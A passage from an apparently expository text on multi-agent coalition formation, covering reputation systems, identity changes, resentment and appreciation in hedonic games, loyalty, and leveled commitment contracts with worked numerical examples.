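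Adding entries causes the opposite problem. An agent can add today any entry it could add later, so its prospects never improve, and only the threat of a decline can make it cooperate. If the record sometimes shows a defection when the agent cooperated, then cooperation also causes declines, and the agent's prospects can fall only a limited number of times. Without such errors, if the record shows every action and nobody can delete entries, agents can sustain full cooperation by refusing to deal with anyone who has a single defection on record. Two friends praising each other therefore do less damage to a complete and accurate record than an agent that can delete its worst entry.

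### Coming back under a new name

Taking a new identity erases an agent's whole record. If strangers start with a trust of 0.5, any agent trusted less than that gains by returning as a stranger, so trust effectively never falls below 0.5. This limits the penalty for desertion. With A's slope of 398, an agent trusted at 0.95 can lose at most 398 × 0.45 = 179 per round, which is enough to deter desertion for gains up to about 1,600 when δ = 0.9. An agent trusted at 0.70 can lose at most 80 per round. A newcomer is already at 0.5, so it can desert its first coalition without penalty.

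Whether a deserter gains by taking a new name depends heavily on the starting score. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents begin with a public score of 1. If they could register again, a single defection would make a new name attractive. The Wilson lower bound, which another 2026 system uses for language-model agents, is much harder to exploit. Under it, B scores 0.77 after 20 stays and one departure, and would need about 13 unbroken stays under a new name to regain that score.

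Friedman and Resnick call this kind of waiting "paying your dues". In their model, two agents who both cooperate earn 1 each per round, and two who both defect earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a randomly chosen fraction α of the population. Established agents sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway.

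Suppose 10% of agents leave each round and the population is large. Established agents then need to exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. An established agent that cheats another gains 1 and returns under a new name. If it is still around in the next round (probability 0.9), it meets an established agent with probability 0.9 and risks getting −1 instead of 1. With probability 0.1 it meets a newcomer and has lost its own chance to exploit one for an extra 1. The expected loss is

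0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.00,

which just cancels the gain.

These dues lower the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers face the dues too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Real communities impose dues in various forms. Online card traders, for example, expected the person without a reputation to send the first card.

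An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy agents may exclude poor ones. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy agents who value money only a hundredth as much as poor agents do. To cancel a wealthy agent's gain of 1, the fee would have to exceed 100, but a poor agent can expect to gain only 10 from its entire stay.

They prefer to allow each person only one lasting identifier per community. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and signs the identifier without seeing it, as one might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. Agents can then cooperate with any newcomer who has such an identifier and refuse those without one. Full cooperation is then possible again, apart from mistakes, as long as nobody can obtain two identifiers.

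### When the future runs out

If n rounds remain after a departure, the loss is

L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) = δL(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and L = 20, a gain of 150 is worth taking only when 17 or fewer rounds remain. In the last round, reputation has no deterrent effect. The steep rise in defaults that Glass and Grosz found before a known break-up fits this pattern.

The problem can spread to earlier rounds. If everyone knows that all agents will desert in the last round, an agent loses nothing by deserting in the round before, since its partners already expect it to desert. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It fails if some agents may be loyal for reasons of their own, because others can then still take a good record as evidence that an agent is one of the loyal ones.

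An uncertain end is less harmful. In Friedman and Resnick's model, agents never know in advance when they will leave, so the risk of leaving only lowers δ. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that agents who choose when to leave may defect just before they do. They cite a model by Tadelis in which agents can secretly sell their name when they retire, which gives them a reason to protect it to the end. The buyer's partners then trust a record that someone else earned.

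### When should a coalition admit a newcomer?

So far, A has turned down B because E was a better choice. A coalition with no fixed number of places also has to consider what a rejected applicant will do next. *Expertise and Trust-based formation of effective coalitions* (Sen, Goswami and Airiau, 2006) examines this in the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a competition in which agents appraise paintings and may ask each other for opinions. Accurate appraisers attract more clients.

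Sen and colleagues simulated ten agents competing for 10,000 clients, with each agent an expert in one of five kinds of painting. Under the testbed's own rule for dividing clients, accuracy attracted so few extra clients that two agents gained almost nothing by cooperating. The researchers proposed a rule that gives each agent clients in inverse proportion to its average error. Two cooperating agents then had about 1,200 clients each, compared with 950 for the others, and a group with all five kinds of expert had about 1,900 per member. Adding a sixth member, who brought no new expertise, reduced this to about 1,630.

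Sen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the five should admit a sixth agent, because it might otherwise form a rival pair and take more of their clients. The paper's formula does not support this. An expert's error is 0.01 and a non-expert's is 0.9, so each member of the complete group has an average error of 0.01 and each member of the pair has 0.544. The pair would attract about 36 clients per member, not the 500 in the paper's table. The five would keep about 1,970 clients each if they rejected the sixth agent, but only 1,650 if they admitted it.

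Their principle still holds when the rival group would be strong. Suppose the five outsiders cover all five kinds of painting. If they formed their own group, everyone would have 1,000 clients. If the original group admits one of them, the other four lack an expert in one kind, and the six members keep about 1,610 clients each even if those four cooperate. Each original member then loses over 300 clients instead of nearly 1,000, so admitting the outsider is worthwhile.

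This gives coalitions a reason to admit known deserters, since a capable deserter may do more harm as a rival than as an unreliable member. Competition between coalitions can therefore weaken the penalty that deserters face when applicants compete for admission.

The calculation assumes that members always help each other honestly. For agents that might not, Sen and colleagues propose that each agent help another only if it expects valuable enough help in return. An agent expects nothing from one it has no history with, so Sen and colleagues add an initial willingness to help. Without it, nobody would help newcomers, and they could never earn trust.

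### The reputation of a whole coalition

Applicants have to judge coalitions too, and they may know little about the individual members. Peleteiro, Burguillo and Chong, in *Exploring Indirect Reciprocity in Complex Networks using Coalitions and Rewiring*, give each coalition a score:

coalition score = ln(number of members) × average score of its members.

Each agent has a score from −5 to 5, which rises by a point when it helps another at a loss to itself and falls by a point when it refuses. The logarithm gives larger coalitions a higher score because members share what they know about each other's scores, and a larger group knows more. Four members who average 3 give a coalition score of 4.2, while twenty who average only 1.5 give 4.5. An applicant that cares more about reliability than information would do better to join the four, despite their lower coalition score.

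The formula also shows which newcomers would improve a coalition's reputation. A group of three with an average score of 4 gains from anyone who scores above 0.7, even if the newcomer lowers the average. A group of twenty with the same average gains only from newcomers who score above 2.7. Large coalitions should therefore be more selective, but in the simulations agents can join without anyone's consent.

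Peleteiro and colleagues simulated 400 agents in social networks. Without coalitions, the agents mostly ended up refusing to help strangers. With coalitions, they learned to help in networks with a few highly connected agents, but not in networks where everyone had a similar number of contacts. They learned to help in both kinds of network once they could also replace their worst contact with the best-scoring member of their coalition.

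These results don't show that the collective score caused the improvement. Joining a coalition also gave agents information about the other members, and the paper reports no version in which agents shared information but chose coalitions by another rule. The agents eventually formed one huge coalition, which left no others to choose between. Individual scores were also reset after every round, so no agent carried a bad reputation for long. An agent that refused to help lost a point even if the agent it refused was a notorious defector.

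Average trust is also the wrong measure when a coalition needs every member. If A trusts two partners completely and the third at 0.1, its average trust is 0.7, the same as if it trusted all three at 0.7. But the chance that nobody leaves is 0.1 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, so a coalition can have a good collective reputation and still depend on its least reliable member.

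## Do coalitions settle down when members resent those who leave?

A bad reputation changes how strangers treat a deserter, but the members it left may also lose interest in its company. This can end a series of departures even if no outsider hears of them. Boehmer and colleagues study this effect, starting from an example in which Alice wants to be alone and Bob endlessly follows her. They argue that real people would not go on like this. Bob might tire of being abandoned, or his effort might win Alice over, and either would end the chase.

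### How history changes preferences

Each agent in the model starts with a value for every other agent, and these values change as agents move between coalitions. Under resentment, when an agent leaves a coalition, each remaining member values that agent one unit less. Under appreciation, when an agent joins a coalition, each existing member values that agent one unit more. The moving agent's own values stay the same.

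Suppose Bob values Alice at 5, Alice values Bob at −10, and being alone is worth 0 to both. With resentment, Bob values Alice at 0 after she has left him five times, and he stops following her. With appreciation, Bob has to join Alice ten times before she values him at 0 and stops leaving. If both effects apply, Bob gives up after five departures, when Alice still values him at −5. But if Alice had initially valued him at −3, she would accept him at his third attempt.

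In this model, the prospect of resentment does not deter agents from leaving, because they consider only whether the next move makes them better off. Alice leaves without thinking about how Bob will feel, but his resentment eventually gives him no reason to follow her. This result also depends on liking having no lower limit, unlike trust.

Boehmer and colleagues compare two ways for an agent to value a coalition. The agent can add up the values it assigns to its companions, which made the group with B, C and D worth 6 to A in the earlier example, or it can take their average, which is 2. The choice matters when a coalition grows. A newcomer whom A values at 1 would raise the sum to 7 but lower the average to 1.75.

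They also vary whether a move needs agreement from the members of the coalition an agent joins, the members of the one it leaves, or nobody. Several agents may leave together to form a new coalition, but only if all of them gain.

### When the moves must come to an end

The table shows what Boehmer and colleagues proved in the revised version of their paper. "Settles" means that the moves always end, whatever the starting point and the order of moves. "Can cycle" means that at least one game allows an endless sequence of moves.

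| Who has to agree | Resentment, sums | Resentment, averages | Appreciation, sums | Appreciation, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Unknown | Can cycle | Unknown | Can cycle |
| The members left behind | Unknown | Unknown | Settles | Unknown |
| The members joined | Settles | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Everyone in a group that moves together | Settles | Unknown | Can cycle | Can cycle |

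With resentment, moves always end if agents never move into a coalition that they like less than being alone. This is true no matter who has to agree to a move, and whether agents use sums or averages. Under the same condition, appreciation can still lead to cycles in every case where the table shows them.

The proof for sums, when a coalition's members must agree to let an agent join, starts from a limit on how often one agent can leave another before the other dislikes it. If B values A at 5, B's value for A becomes negative after A has left B at most six times. Every pair has such a limit, so eventually agents leave only members who dislike them. From then on, no move makes anybody worse off, because the mover gains, the members it joins have agreed, and those it leaves are no worse off without it. Further resentment only makes the alternatives look worse. There are finitely many coalitions,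 so each agent eventually runs out of better ones.

When nobody has to agree to a move, a coalition cannot turn a deserter away, so the proof needs the extra condition. If D kept leaving A, the value A places on D would eventually fall so low that no coalition containing D could be better for A than being alone, however much A liked the other members. A would then never join D again. So after some point, no agent is deserted by a companion whose coalition it joined. An agent that moves again leaves exactly the coalition it chose last time for one it likes better, which it can do only finitely many times.

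Two of the unknown entries under resentment with sums, the one for free moves and the one for moves that the members left behind can veto, are the same question. If free moves went on forever, agents would eventually leave only members who were happy to see them go, so the veto would make no difference. The conference version of the paper also claimed that free moves with sums can cycle regularly under resentment if and only if they can under appreciation. Boehmer and colleagues later found an error in the proof, so the claim is now a conjecture.

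### Why resentment is the stronger force

The cycle of three agents from the first section shows the difference. Agent 1 prefers 2 as a partner, 2 prefers 3, and 3 prefers 1. Each agent values its preferred partner at 4 and the other at 1, and agents 1 and 2 start as partners.

Each time an agent's preferred partner leaves, the agent values that partner less. The cycle stops after eight moves, when agent 1 values agents 2 and 3 equally at 1 and so stays with agent 3, leaving agent 2 alone. Appreciation also stops the cycle if only the agent that moves counts as joining. After seven moves, agents 2 and 3 are together and value each other at 4.

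But suppose that when two agents agree to form a pair, each appreciates the other and values it by one more. Over a full cycle, every value in the game rises by the same amount, so each agent's preferred partner stays ahead and the cycle never ends. Boehmer and colleagues use the same values of 4 and 1 to prove that appreciation cannot guarantee an end to group moves. As they explain it, resentment removes the friendships that cause instability, while appreciation cannot completely cancel them.

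The cycle under averages works similarly. In the example, six agents make 18 moves, and each agent leaves every other exactly once. All the values therefore fall by one per cycle, and so does the average value of every coalition with at least two members. The agents' ranking of these coalitions never changes, so the moves can repeat forever. With sums, a large coalition would lose more value than a small one, which would change the ranking.

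Self-interested agents would not keep cycling like this for long, though. After 1,000 cycles, one of the six agents leaves a coalition it values at −980 for one it values at about −847, although it could get 0 by being alone. Any agent that moves into a coalition it likes less than being alone has this better option. The cycle can therefore continue forever only if agents accept any improvement and repeatedly overlook the best one.

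A more realistic threat to the theorems is that an agent's resentment may not stay the same from one departure to the next. The proofs allow each agent a different fixed amount of resentment per departure, but they don't cover amounts that shrink. If Bob's resentment halved each time, his value for Alice would fall by 1, then ½, then ¼ and so on, and the total loss would never exceed 2. He would always value Alice above 3 and never stop following her.

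Forgiveness has the same effect. Suppose a tenth of Bob's accumulated resentment fades each round. He gives up after Alice's seventh departure, but one round later he values her at 0.3 and follows her again. Forgiveness worked differently in Ali and Miller's model, where the prospect of it made victims more willing to report a cheat.

Whether coalitions settle down also depends on who holds the grudge. Boehmer and colleagues consider agents that turn against those they have left, as people sometimes do to justify a break. Alice then likes Bob less each time she leaves him, but he is as eager to join her as before, so the chase continues. Single-agent moves are guaranteed to end if agents value a coalition by adding up how much they like each member and need the consent of the members they join, who can then turn Bob away. If agents care only about a coalition's size, resentment towards particular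 members has no effect.

### What happened in the simulations

The theorems don't establish how long settling takes or what the final coalitions look like. Boehmer and colleagues therefore simulated 100 games with 50 agents each, using sums. Every agent started alone. At each step, the program randomly picked one of the moves that would benefit the agent making it. Moves didn't require anyone else's consent. The program stopped when no agent wanted to move, or after 100,000 moves.

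In one set of games, each agent's value for each other agent was a random whole number from −100 to 100. Without resentment or appreciation, none of the 100 games settled. This is unsurprising because in about half of all pairs, one agent likes the other but is disliked in return, as with Alice and Bob. With resentment, appreciation or both, every game settled. In a second set, described below, the values followed a pattern.

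| Values | Effect | Moves until settled | Number of coalitions | Size of the largest | Agents that would still move by their original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Resentment | 60,055 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Random | Appreciation | 4,309 | 2.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 |
| Random | Both | 15,261 | 5.3 | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| Patterned | Resentment | 968 | 25.7 | 25.2 | 5.1 |
| Patterned | Appreciation | 1,226 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 5.1 |
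| Patterned | Both | 694 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 4.7 |

When resentful agents started with random values for one another, they stopped moving only when no agent liked any other, and all 50 ended up alone in every game. The values fell by 51 on average, about twice the drop needed to bring every positive value down to 0, because agents kept leaving companions who already disliked them.

The number of moves also grew with the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 60 multiplied it by 47 under resentment, but only by 11 under appreciation. Under resentment, each friendship has to wear down separately, and the number of possible friendships grows 39-fold over the same range.

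Appreciative agents typically gathered in one large coalition. A member liked only 59% of its companions on average, but its high values for some of them outweighed its dislike of the rest. By their original values, an average of 18.7 of the 50 agents would have been better off alone. The agents' average utility was 589 by their final values, but most of that probably came from appreciation itself, which raised values by 12.8 on average. That adds about 500 for an agent with 40 companions.

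Combining the two effects gave more moderate results. It took longer than appreciation alone because the effects partly cancelled out, but it produced several medium-sized coalitions. Only 2.3 agents would originally have preferred to be alone. Individual relationships still changed a good deal, with a typical value ending about 12 points from where it started, although the average hardly moved.

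### Games with a pattern

In the paper's second set of games, each agent had a general quality between −100 and 100. Other agents valued it at around this number, with a standard deviation of 10, so they largely agreed on who was worth having in a coalition. Three of the 100 games settled when agents felt neither resentment nor appreciation, and all 100 settled when they felt either one. The usual outcome was one coalition of about 25 agents, with nearly everyone else alone or in pairs.

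The reported outcomes do not fit the description of the games. Boehmer and colleagues also ran 100 games with 25 agents, of which 13 settled without any resentment or appreciation. On average, those 13 ended with one coalition of 13.5 agents and all the others alone. The coalition's members valued each other at about 51. If the outsiders had valued the members about as highly, each outsider would have gained nearly 700 by joining, and nobody could have refused it entry, so the structure could not have been stable.

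The results would make sense if each agent's values varied around its own average instead, so that half the agents liked nearly everybody and the other half liked almost nobody. The sociable agents would then stay together, and the loners would stay alone. Only agents with mixed feelings, whose averages were close to 0, would keep moving. About a tenth of the agents would be in this group, which matches the five in 50 that would still have moved based on their original values.

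If this reading is right, the simulations show that resentment does little damage when most agents know whether they want company. In the 13 games that settled anyway, resentful agents reached the same or nearly the same coalitions, with an average utility of 343 instead of 344. But the simulations do not show what happens when everyone wants the same few partners. Outsiders could then join the best coalition uninvited, and resentment would put them off only after its valued members had left them many times.

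The quick settling also depended on the small standard deviation. When it was 60, resentful agents failed to settle within 100,000 moves in 7 of 100 games, and when it was 100, they failed in 75. Appreciative agents always settled. Boehmer and colleagues attribute the failures to values that start higher and so take longer to wear down, which suggests that the games would have settled eventually. But the theorems leave open the case of free moves with sums, so nobody has proved that they would.

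### A stable outcome can be a bad one

When all 50 agents dislike each other, staying alone is stable, but by their original values they have lost a great deal. In the random games, an agent has on average 12 others that it likes and that like it back. All 50 could almost always be divided into pairs that like each other, and each agent could then expect a value of about 50 instead of 0.

This is a loss if Alice would be as good a partner as ever and Bob avoids her only because he is tired of her leaving. If he no longer enjoys her company, he is right to stay away. The model represents both cases the same way, so its final utilities don't show which one applies.

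Other ways of stabilising coalitions can have a similar drawback. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), higher coordination costs made more of the outcomes Nash stable, but the coalitions were smaller and total welfare was lower.

A central coordinator might try to do better by guiding agents to a good stable structure before they damage their friendships, but finding the moves that lead there is hard. Boehmer and colleagues prove that even deciding whether agents can settle within a given number of moves is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. This holds whether agents feel resentment, appreciation or neither.

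*Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* (Frank, Novaković and Romen, 2026) studies a coordinator that restores stability each time an agent's values change, while moving as few agents as possible. Finding a nearby stable structure is again hard in general, whether or not moves need consent. But the paper gives fast methods for some games in which any two agents value each other equally and the members left behind can veto a move. Over a long series of changes, these methods keep the average amount of reorganisation within a fixed limit.

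If members of both the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins can veto the move, agents always stop moving eventually, even without resentment. Zech and Bullinger show that when agents value a coalition by adding up their values for its other members, agents who start alone can always reach a stable structure in a number of moves proportional to the number of agents. But they may need exponentially many moves if they make any permitted move, and nobody knows an efficient way to find a short sequence.

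### Loyalty instead of resentment

Resentment changes an agent's preferences after somebody has left, but agents could also consider their companions' interests from the start. In *Loyalty in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Kober (2021) say an agent is loyal to another if it would rather be in a pair with that agent than alone. A loyal agent values a coalition at the lowest of its own utility and the utilities of the members it is loyal to.

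Loyalty stops Bob from chasing Alice. He gets 5 from being with her, but she gets −10, so a loyal Bob values the pair at −10 and leaves her alone. Loyalty also stops the three agents from cycling. In every possible pair, one partner gets 4 and the other gets 1, so a loyal agent values every pair at 1 and has no reason to switch. Under resentment, the same agents needed eight moves to settle, and their friendships suffered.

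The rule can also be applied repeatedly. An agent then takes the minimum over its friends' loyal utilities, which already take their own friends into account, so each repetition extends the agent's concern one link further. After at most as many repetitions as there are agents, all members connected by a chain of mutual friendships value their coalition at what its worst-off member gets.

Bullinger and Kober prove that games with this shared standard always have a coalition structure in the core, and that one such structure is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other structure is better for some agent without being worse for another. This is mainly because members now agree on what their coalition is worth. The best possible coalition can form first, since none of its members can do better elsewhere. The best coalition among the remaining agents can form next, and so on.

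Loyalty makes it harder for an agent to identify its best coalition. If an agent without loyalty values a coalition by adding up its values for the other members, its best coalition contains everyone it likes and nobody it dislikes. A loyal agent also has to consider whom its friends like, and Bullinger and Kober show that finding its best coalition is NP-complete even if every agent is either a friend or an enemy. If agents average their values instead of adding them, the problem remains easy when any two agents value each other equally.

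This kind of loyalty does not make agents reluctant to leave. Suppose B and C are partners who each get 3, and D offers B a partnership in which each would get 4. A loyal B accepts because it counts only the utility of agents in the coalition it is considering. C is not in that coalition, so B ignores C's drop in utility from 3 to 0.

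## How high should the price of leaving be?

A leaving fine makes agents consider how much their partners lose when they leave. Suppose B would gain 300 by moving to another coalition, and A, C and D would lose 200 between them. The move is worth making, because the gain exceeds the loss by 100. If B has to pay its old partners 200, it still leaves and keeps 100, and they are no worse off. A fine of 400 would make B stay, and nobody would get the extra 100. With no fine, B would leave even for a gain of 50, though the others would lose 200.

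The best fine therefore equals the harm the departure causes. In the earlier example, A expects 920 if B stays and 522 if B leaves, so B should pay A 398. If E, whom A trusts at 0.7, can replace B immediately, A loses only 119, so B should pay 119. Some departures do no harm. In the hedonic example, A values D at −2 and would prefer D to leave.

A fine that fully compensates A also makes A's trust in B irrelevant. If A trusts B at t and receives a fine f when B leaves, the coalition is worth

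920t + (522 + f)(1 − t)

to A. With f = 398, this is 920 whatever t is. A no longer has to predict whether B will stay, only whether B will pay. With f = 500, A would be better off if B left, and might try to drive B out.

### Fines compared with lost reputation

A damaged reputation can deter B as effectively as a fine, but it does not compensate anyone. The table compares the two when B would gain 300 by leaving and the others would lose 200.

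| Penalty for leaving | Does B leave? | Change for B | Change for A, C and D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | +300 | −200 | +100 |
| Fine of 200 | Yes | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Fine of 400 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reputation loss of 200 | Yes | +100 | −200 | −100 |
| Reputation loss of 400 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total for a reputation loss of 200 is slightly too pessimistic. When a coalition rejects B and admits E instead, E gains a place, and the news about B may save other coalitions from a bad choice. But these benefits go to outsiders, not to the agents B left. Resentment can waste even more, since in some simulations it left every agent alone.

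The two penalties also add up. If B would pay a fine of 200 and lose another 180 through its reputation, leaving would cost it 380, so it turns down a move that would have benefited everyone. Outsiders should therefore treat a member that leaves and pays full compensation as having kept its agreement. The 2013 model by Ghaffarizadeh and Allan combines a leaving fine, a minimum stay and a deduction for reputation, so it may well block such moves.

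### Contracts that either side can cancel

Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed leveled commitment contracts, which let either side withdraw for any reason by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Such a contract commits neither side if the penalties are zero and becomes binding if they are very high.

The older alternative was a contingency contract, which specifies what each side must do after each possible event. But agents can't foresee every event, and the number of combinations of events grows quickly. If only one agent observes an event, it may also lie about it. A leveled commitment contract avoids these problems because each agent decides whether to leave based on what it knows, and nobody has to check its reasons.

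*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives an example with two agents, here called a client and a supplier. The client wants a job done, and each side expects another offer later. The lowest price the client can get elsewhere is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the highest offer the supplier can get elsewhere is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 110. No binding contract suits both, because the client would pay at most its average alternative of 50 and the supplier would want at least its average of 55.

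Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the client withdraws and 20 if the supplier does. The supplier decides first, and neither knows the other's outside offer. If the supplier stays, the client will withdraw only if it can find a price below 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, which has a probability of 0.225. A supplier with an outside offer of w therefore compares

- withdrawing: w − 20
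- staying: 0.225 × (w + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5.

If the supplier stays and the client withdraws, the supplier can still take its outside offer, and it collects a penalty of 30 instead of paying one of 20. It therefore withdraws only for offers above 87.0, although any offer above 72.5 would cover its penalty. With an offer of 80, it would get 60 by withdrawing but can expect 65.4 by waiting.

Both sides still benefit from the contract. The client's expected cost falls from 50 to 45.8, and the supplier's expected income rises from 55 to 61.7.

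However, waiting for the other side to withdraw can leave both worse off. Suppose the supplier has an offer of 80 and the client has found a price of 25. The supplier waits for the client to withdraw, but the client stays because leaving would cost it 25 + 30 = 55, which is more than 52.5. The job goes ahead at 52.5. If the supplier had withdrawn, it would have paid the client 20 and kept 60, and the client's net cost would have been only 25 − 20 = 5.

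If the two must decide at the same time, both hold out for better outside offers than they need to cover their penalties. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, the client's penalty is 26.25 and the supplier's is 30, and both pay if both withdraw. The client withdraws only if its outside price is below 20.5, although 26.25 would be low enough to cover its penalty. The supplier withdraws only if it is offered at least 90.2, although 82.5 would cover its penalty. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* provides methods for calculating these thresholds.

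### Why a right to withdraw can help both sides

Leveled commitment can improve on a binding contract even when both sides would accept the binding one. Suppose a client and a supplier have a binding contract at a price of 45. The client's outside price is again anywhere from 0 to 100, and the supplier could get 40 elsewhere on average. They raise the price to 46, let the client withdraw for 6, and set the supplier's penalty so high that it would never withdraw.

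The supplier expects 46 whether or not the client withdraws, because it gets 40 plus the penalty of 6 if the client does. The client withdraws whenever it finds a price below 40. This happens 40% of the time, and the client then pays 26 on average, including the penalty. The client's expected cost is 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 26 = 38, so it saves 7 and the supplier gains 1.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that any binding contract can be improved in this way if the client might find a price below the supplier's average outside offer, or if the supplier might get an offer above the client's average outside price. The proof assumes that outside offers have limits, so that a high enough penalty can prevent one side from withdrawing.

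The penalties of 30 and 20 in the first example are too high. If the supplier withdraws, the client's expected cost rises by only 0.03, because the client can usually find someone else at a similar price. With the contract price still at 52.5, penalties of about 19 for the client and 3 for the supplier maximize the two sides' combined gain from having a contract, raising it from 10.9 to 13.5. Each penalty then equals the expected harm to the other side, as in the example of B's departure. The combined gain could reach 15.2 if the two sides shared all their information and parted whenever the supplier's outside offer was higher than the client's outside price.

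The best penalties depend on the contract price. Sandholm and Lesser cite a later proof that the two sides can adjust the price, and then fit the penalties to it, to divide the largest possible gain in any way that leaves neither worse off.

The right to withdraw is of little use if the abandoned agent has no other offer. Suppose the supplier has to reject its only other offer before it signs, and will earn nothing if the client withdraws. If the client then finds a price of 20 elsewhere, it saves 32.5 by withdrawing, but the supplier loses 52.5. Any penalty that compensated the supplier would be larger than the client's saving. Coalition members are often in the supplier's position, because they turned down other offers to join.

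Misplaced trust can also make a bad contract look attractive. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a supplier gives up a guaranteed 55 to sign at a price of 60, with a penalty of 10 if the client withdraws. The supplier believes the client will never find a price low enough to make withdrawing worthwhile, so it expects 60. In fact, the client withdraws half the time, leaving the supplier with only the 10, so the supplier's true expected income is 35. The client judged its own prospects correctly and comes out slightly ahead.

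### Why low penalties did best

Andersson and Sandholm (2001), in *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents*, tested penalties in simulations where agents made many contracts in sequence. The agents differed in whether they pursued their own interests or the highest total welfare, and in whether they looked beyond the next step. The simulations also varied in how agents met, how they set prices, and whether penalties rose over time. In every setting, the best penalties were low but above zero, and contracts with these penalties did better than binding contracts or contracts without commitment.

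The exact penalty mattered less when agents looked ahead. Surprisingly, when penalties were low, short-sighted agents reached higher total welfare, and did so sooner, if they were self-interested rather than cooperative.

One reason to charge a penalty for leaving is that agents could otherwise cancel and renew the same contracts endlessly. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that start low and rise with time, so that agents can correct early mistakes for a small penalty but won't undo long chains of agreements. They cite Andersson and Sandholm's finding that the increases must depend at least partly on a common clock, because short-sighted agents can still keep cancelling and renewing the same contracts if each new contract resets the penalty.

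An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, compared ways of choosing the penalty. Their agents traded tasks with several possible partners and did not know each other's circumstances. Total welfare was higher when the agents negotiated the penalty than when it was fixed or set as a percentage of the price. The negotiation was limited, though, because the agent with the task proposed both the price and the penalty, and the other could only accept or refuse.

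Charging every member the same fine for leaving is unlikely to suit a coalition, because the harm a member does by leaving depends on who could replace it and how much of its work is unfinished. The members usually know these things better than the designer of the system.

### Who makes the leaver pay?

These contracts work only if agents that withdraw pay the penalty. A court or market operator might enforce payment. Sandholm and Lesser report that Mitsubishi used leveled commitment contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

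Without such an authority, each member could pay a deposit when it joins and lose it when it leaves. But someone has to hold the money, and poor agents may not be able to afford the deposit. The remaining members may also have reason to push a member out, especially if the deposit is larger than the harm its departure would cause them. They would need a rule that any member expelled without good cause gets its deposit back.

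Reputation can enforce a fine too. Suppose outsiders avoid agents that leave without paying their fine, but not agents that pay. They then need to know only whether an agent paid, not why it left. If B values each round 0.9 times as much as the one before, it will pay a fine of 200 as long as it would otherwise lose more than about 22 in every later round. B then keeps its reputation, and its old partners receive the 200.

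Each side still has a reason to announce its decision last, because if the other withdraws first, it can claim that it meant to stay and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the agents first exchange encrypted decisions and then send each other the keys, so that neither can change its decision after seeing the other's. However, this doesn't force an agent that withdraws to pay the penalty.

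A fine for leaving may also encourage members to stay without doing their work. If B has an offer worth 300 more than its place in the coalition but would have to pay 400 to leave, it may remain a member in name and do as little as possible. The coalition then gets neither B's work nor the fine. Leveled commitment contracts rest on the assumption that an agent that stays also does its part, so coalitions need a separate penalty for members that do not.

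### When leaving is the only defence

Some agents leave because another member has failed them. Suppose D stops delivering, A's gain falls from 1,000 to 300, and A could get 600 elsewhere. A fixed fine of 400 would trap A in the coalition, because leaving would bring it only 200. A fine of 200 would let A leave, but if the three remaining members shared it equally, D would receive a third of it.

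Early researchers saw free movement mainly as a danger because, as Gibbons and colleagues (2016) recount, a free-rider could exploit one group of cooperators and move on to the next before anyone could retaliate. But cooperators can move too, and in *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) studied whether free movement helps free-riders or cooperators more.

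Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents that played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. An agent that cooperated lost 1 and gave its partner a benefit between 1 and 6. In one version, pairs stayed together until chance separated them. In the other, either partner could also leave after any round. Agents didn't know how a new partner had behaved before. Successful strategies spread, and random changes introduced new ones. Averaged over all the benefits and separation rates tested, cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave, and it was not lower for any combination. The researchers point out that the 42% depends on the range of benefits they chose.

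Free exit prevents agents from cooperating fully from the start. Suppose the benefit is 3 and each pair has a 90% chance of surviving a round unless somebody leaves. If everyone cooperates immediately, each agent earns 2 per round, but an agent that defects and changes partners every round earns 3. To protect themselves, the others can defect in the first round, cooperate from the second, and leave any partner that does not do the same. They then average 1.8 per round, while an agent that waits through the first round, defects in the second and leaves averages only 1.42. The round of mutual defection works like the dues required of newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

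The option to leave helped for two reasons. Cooperators left less reliable partners, so they ended up with partners about as reliable as themselves. Populations in which everyone defected also became easier to change.

### Walking away from a group

Leaving can work even when agents don't know which member is at fault. *Principles of cooperation across systems* sums up the "Walk Away" strategy as "stay if things are good, otherwise leave". In the simulations in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?*, agents followed this rule in a public goods game, in which everyone in a group shares what the contributors produce. Each agent left its group if its returns fell below a threshold.

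Suppose five agents can each pay 1 into a pot, which is tripled and divided equally among them. If all five pay, each earns 3 − 1 = 2. If one doesn't pay, it earns 2.4 and the others earn 1.4 each. With a threshold of 1, the four contributors stay and the free-rider keeps its advantage. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, they leave, and the free-rider earns nothing alone.

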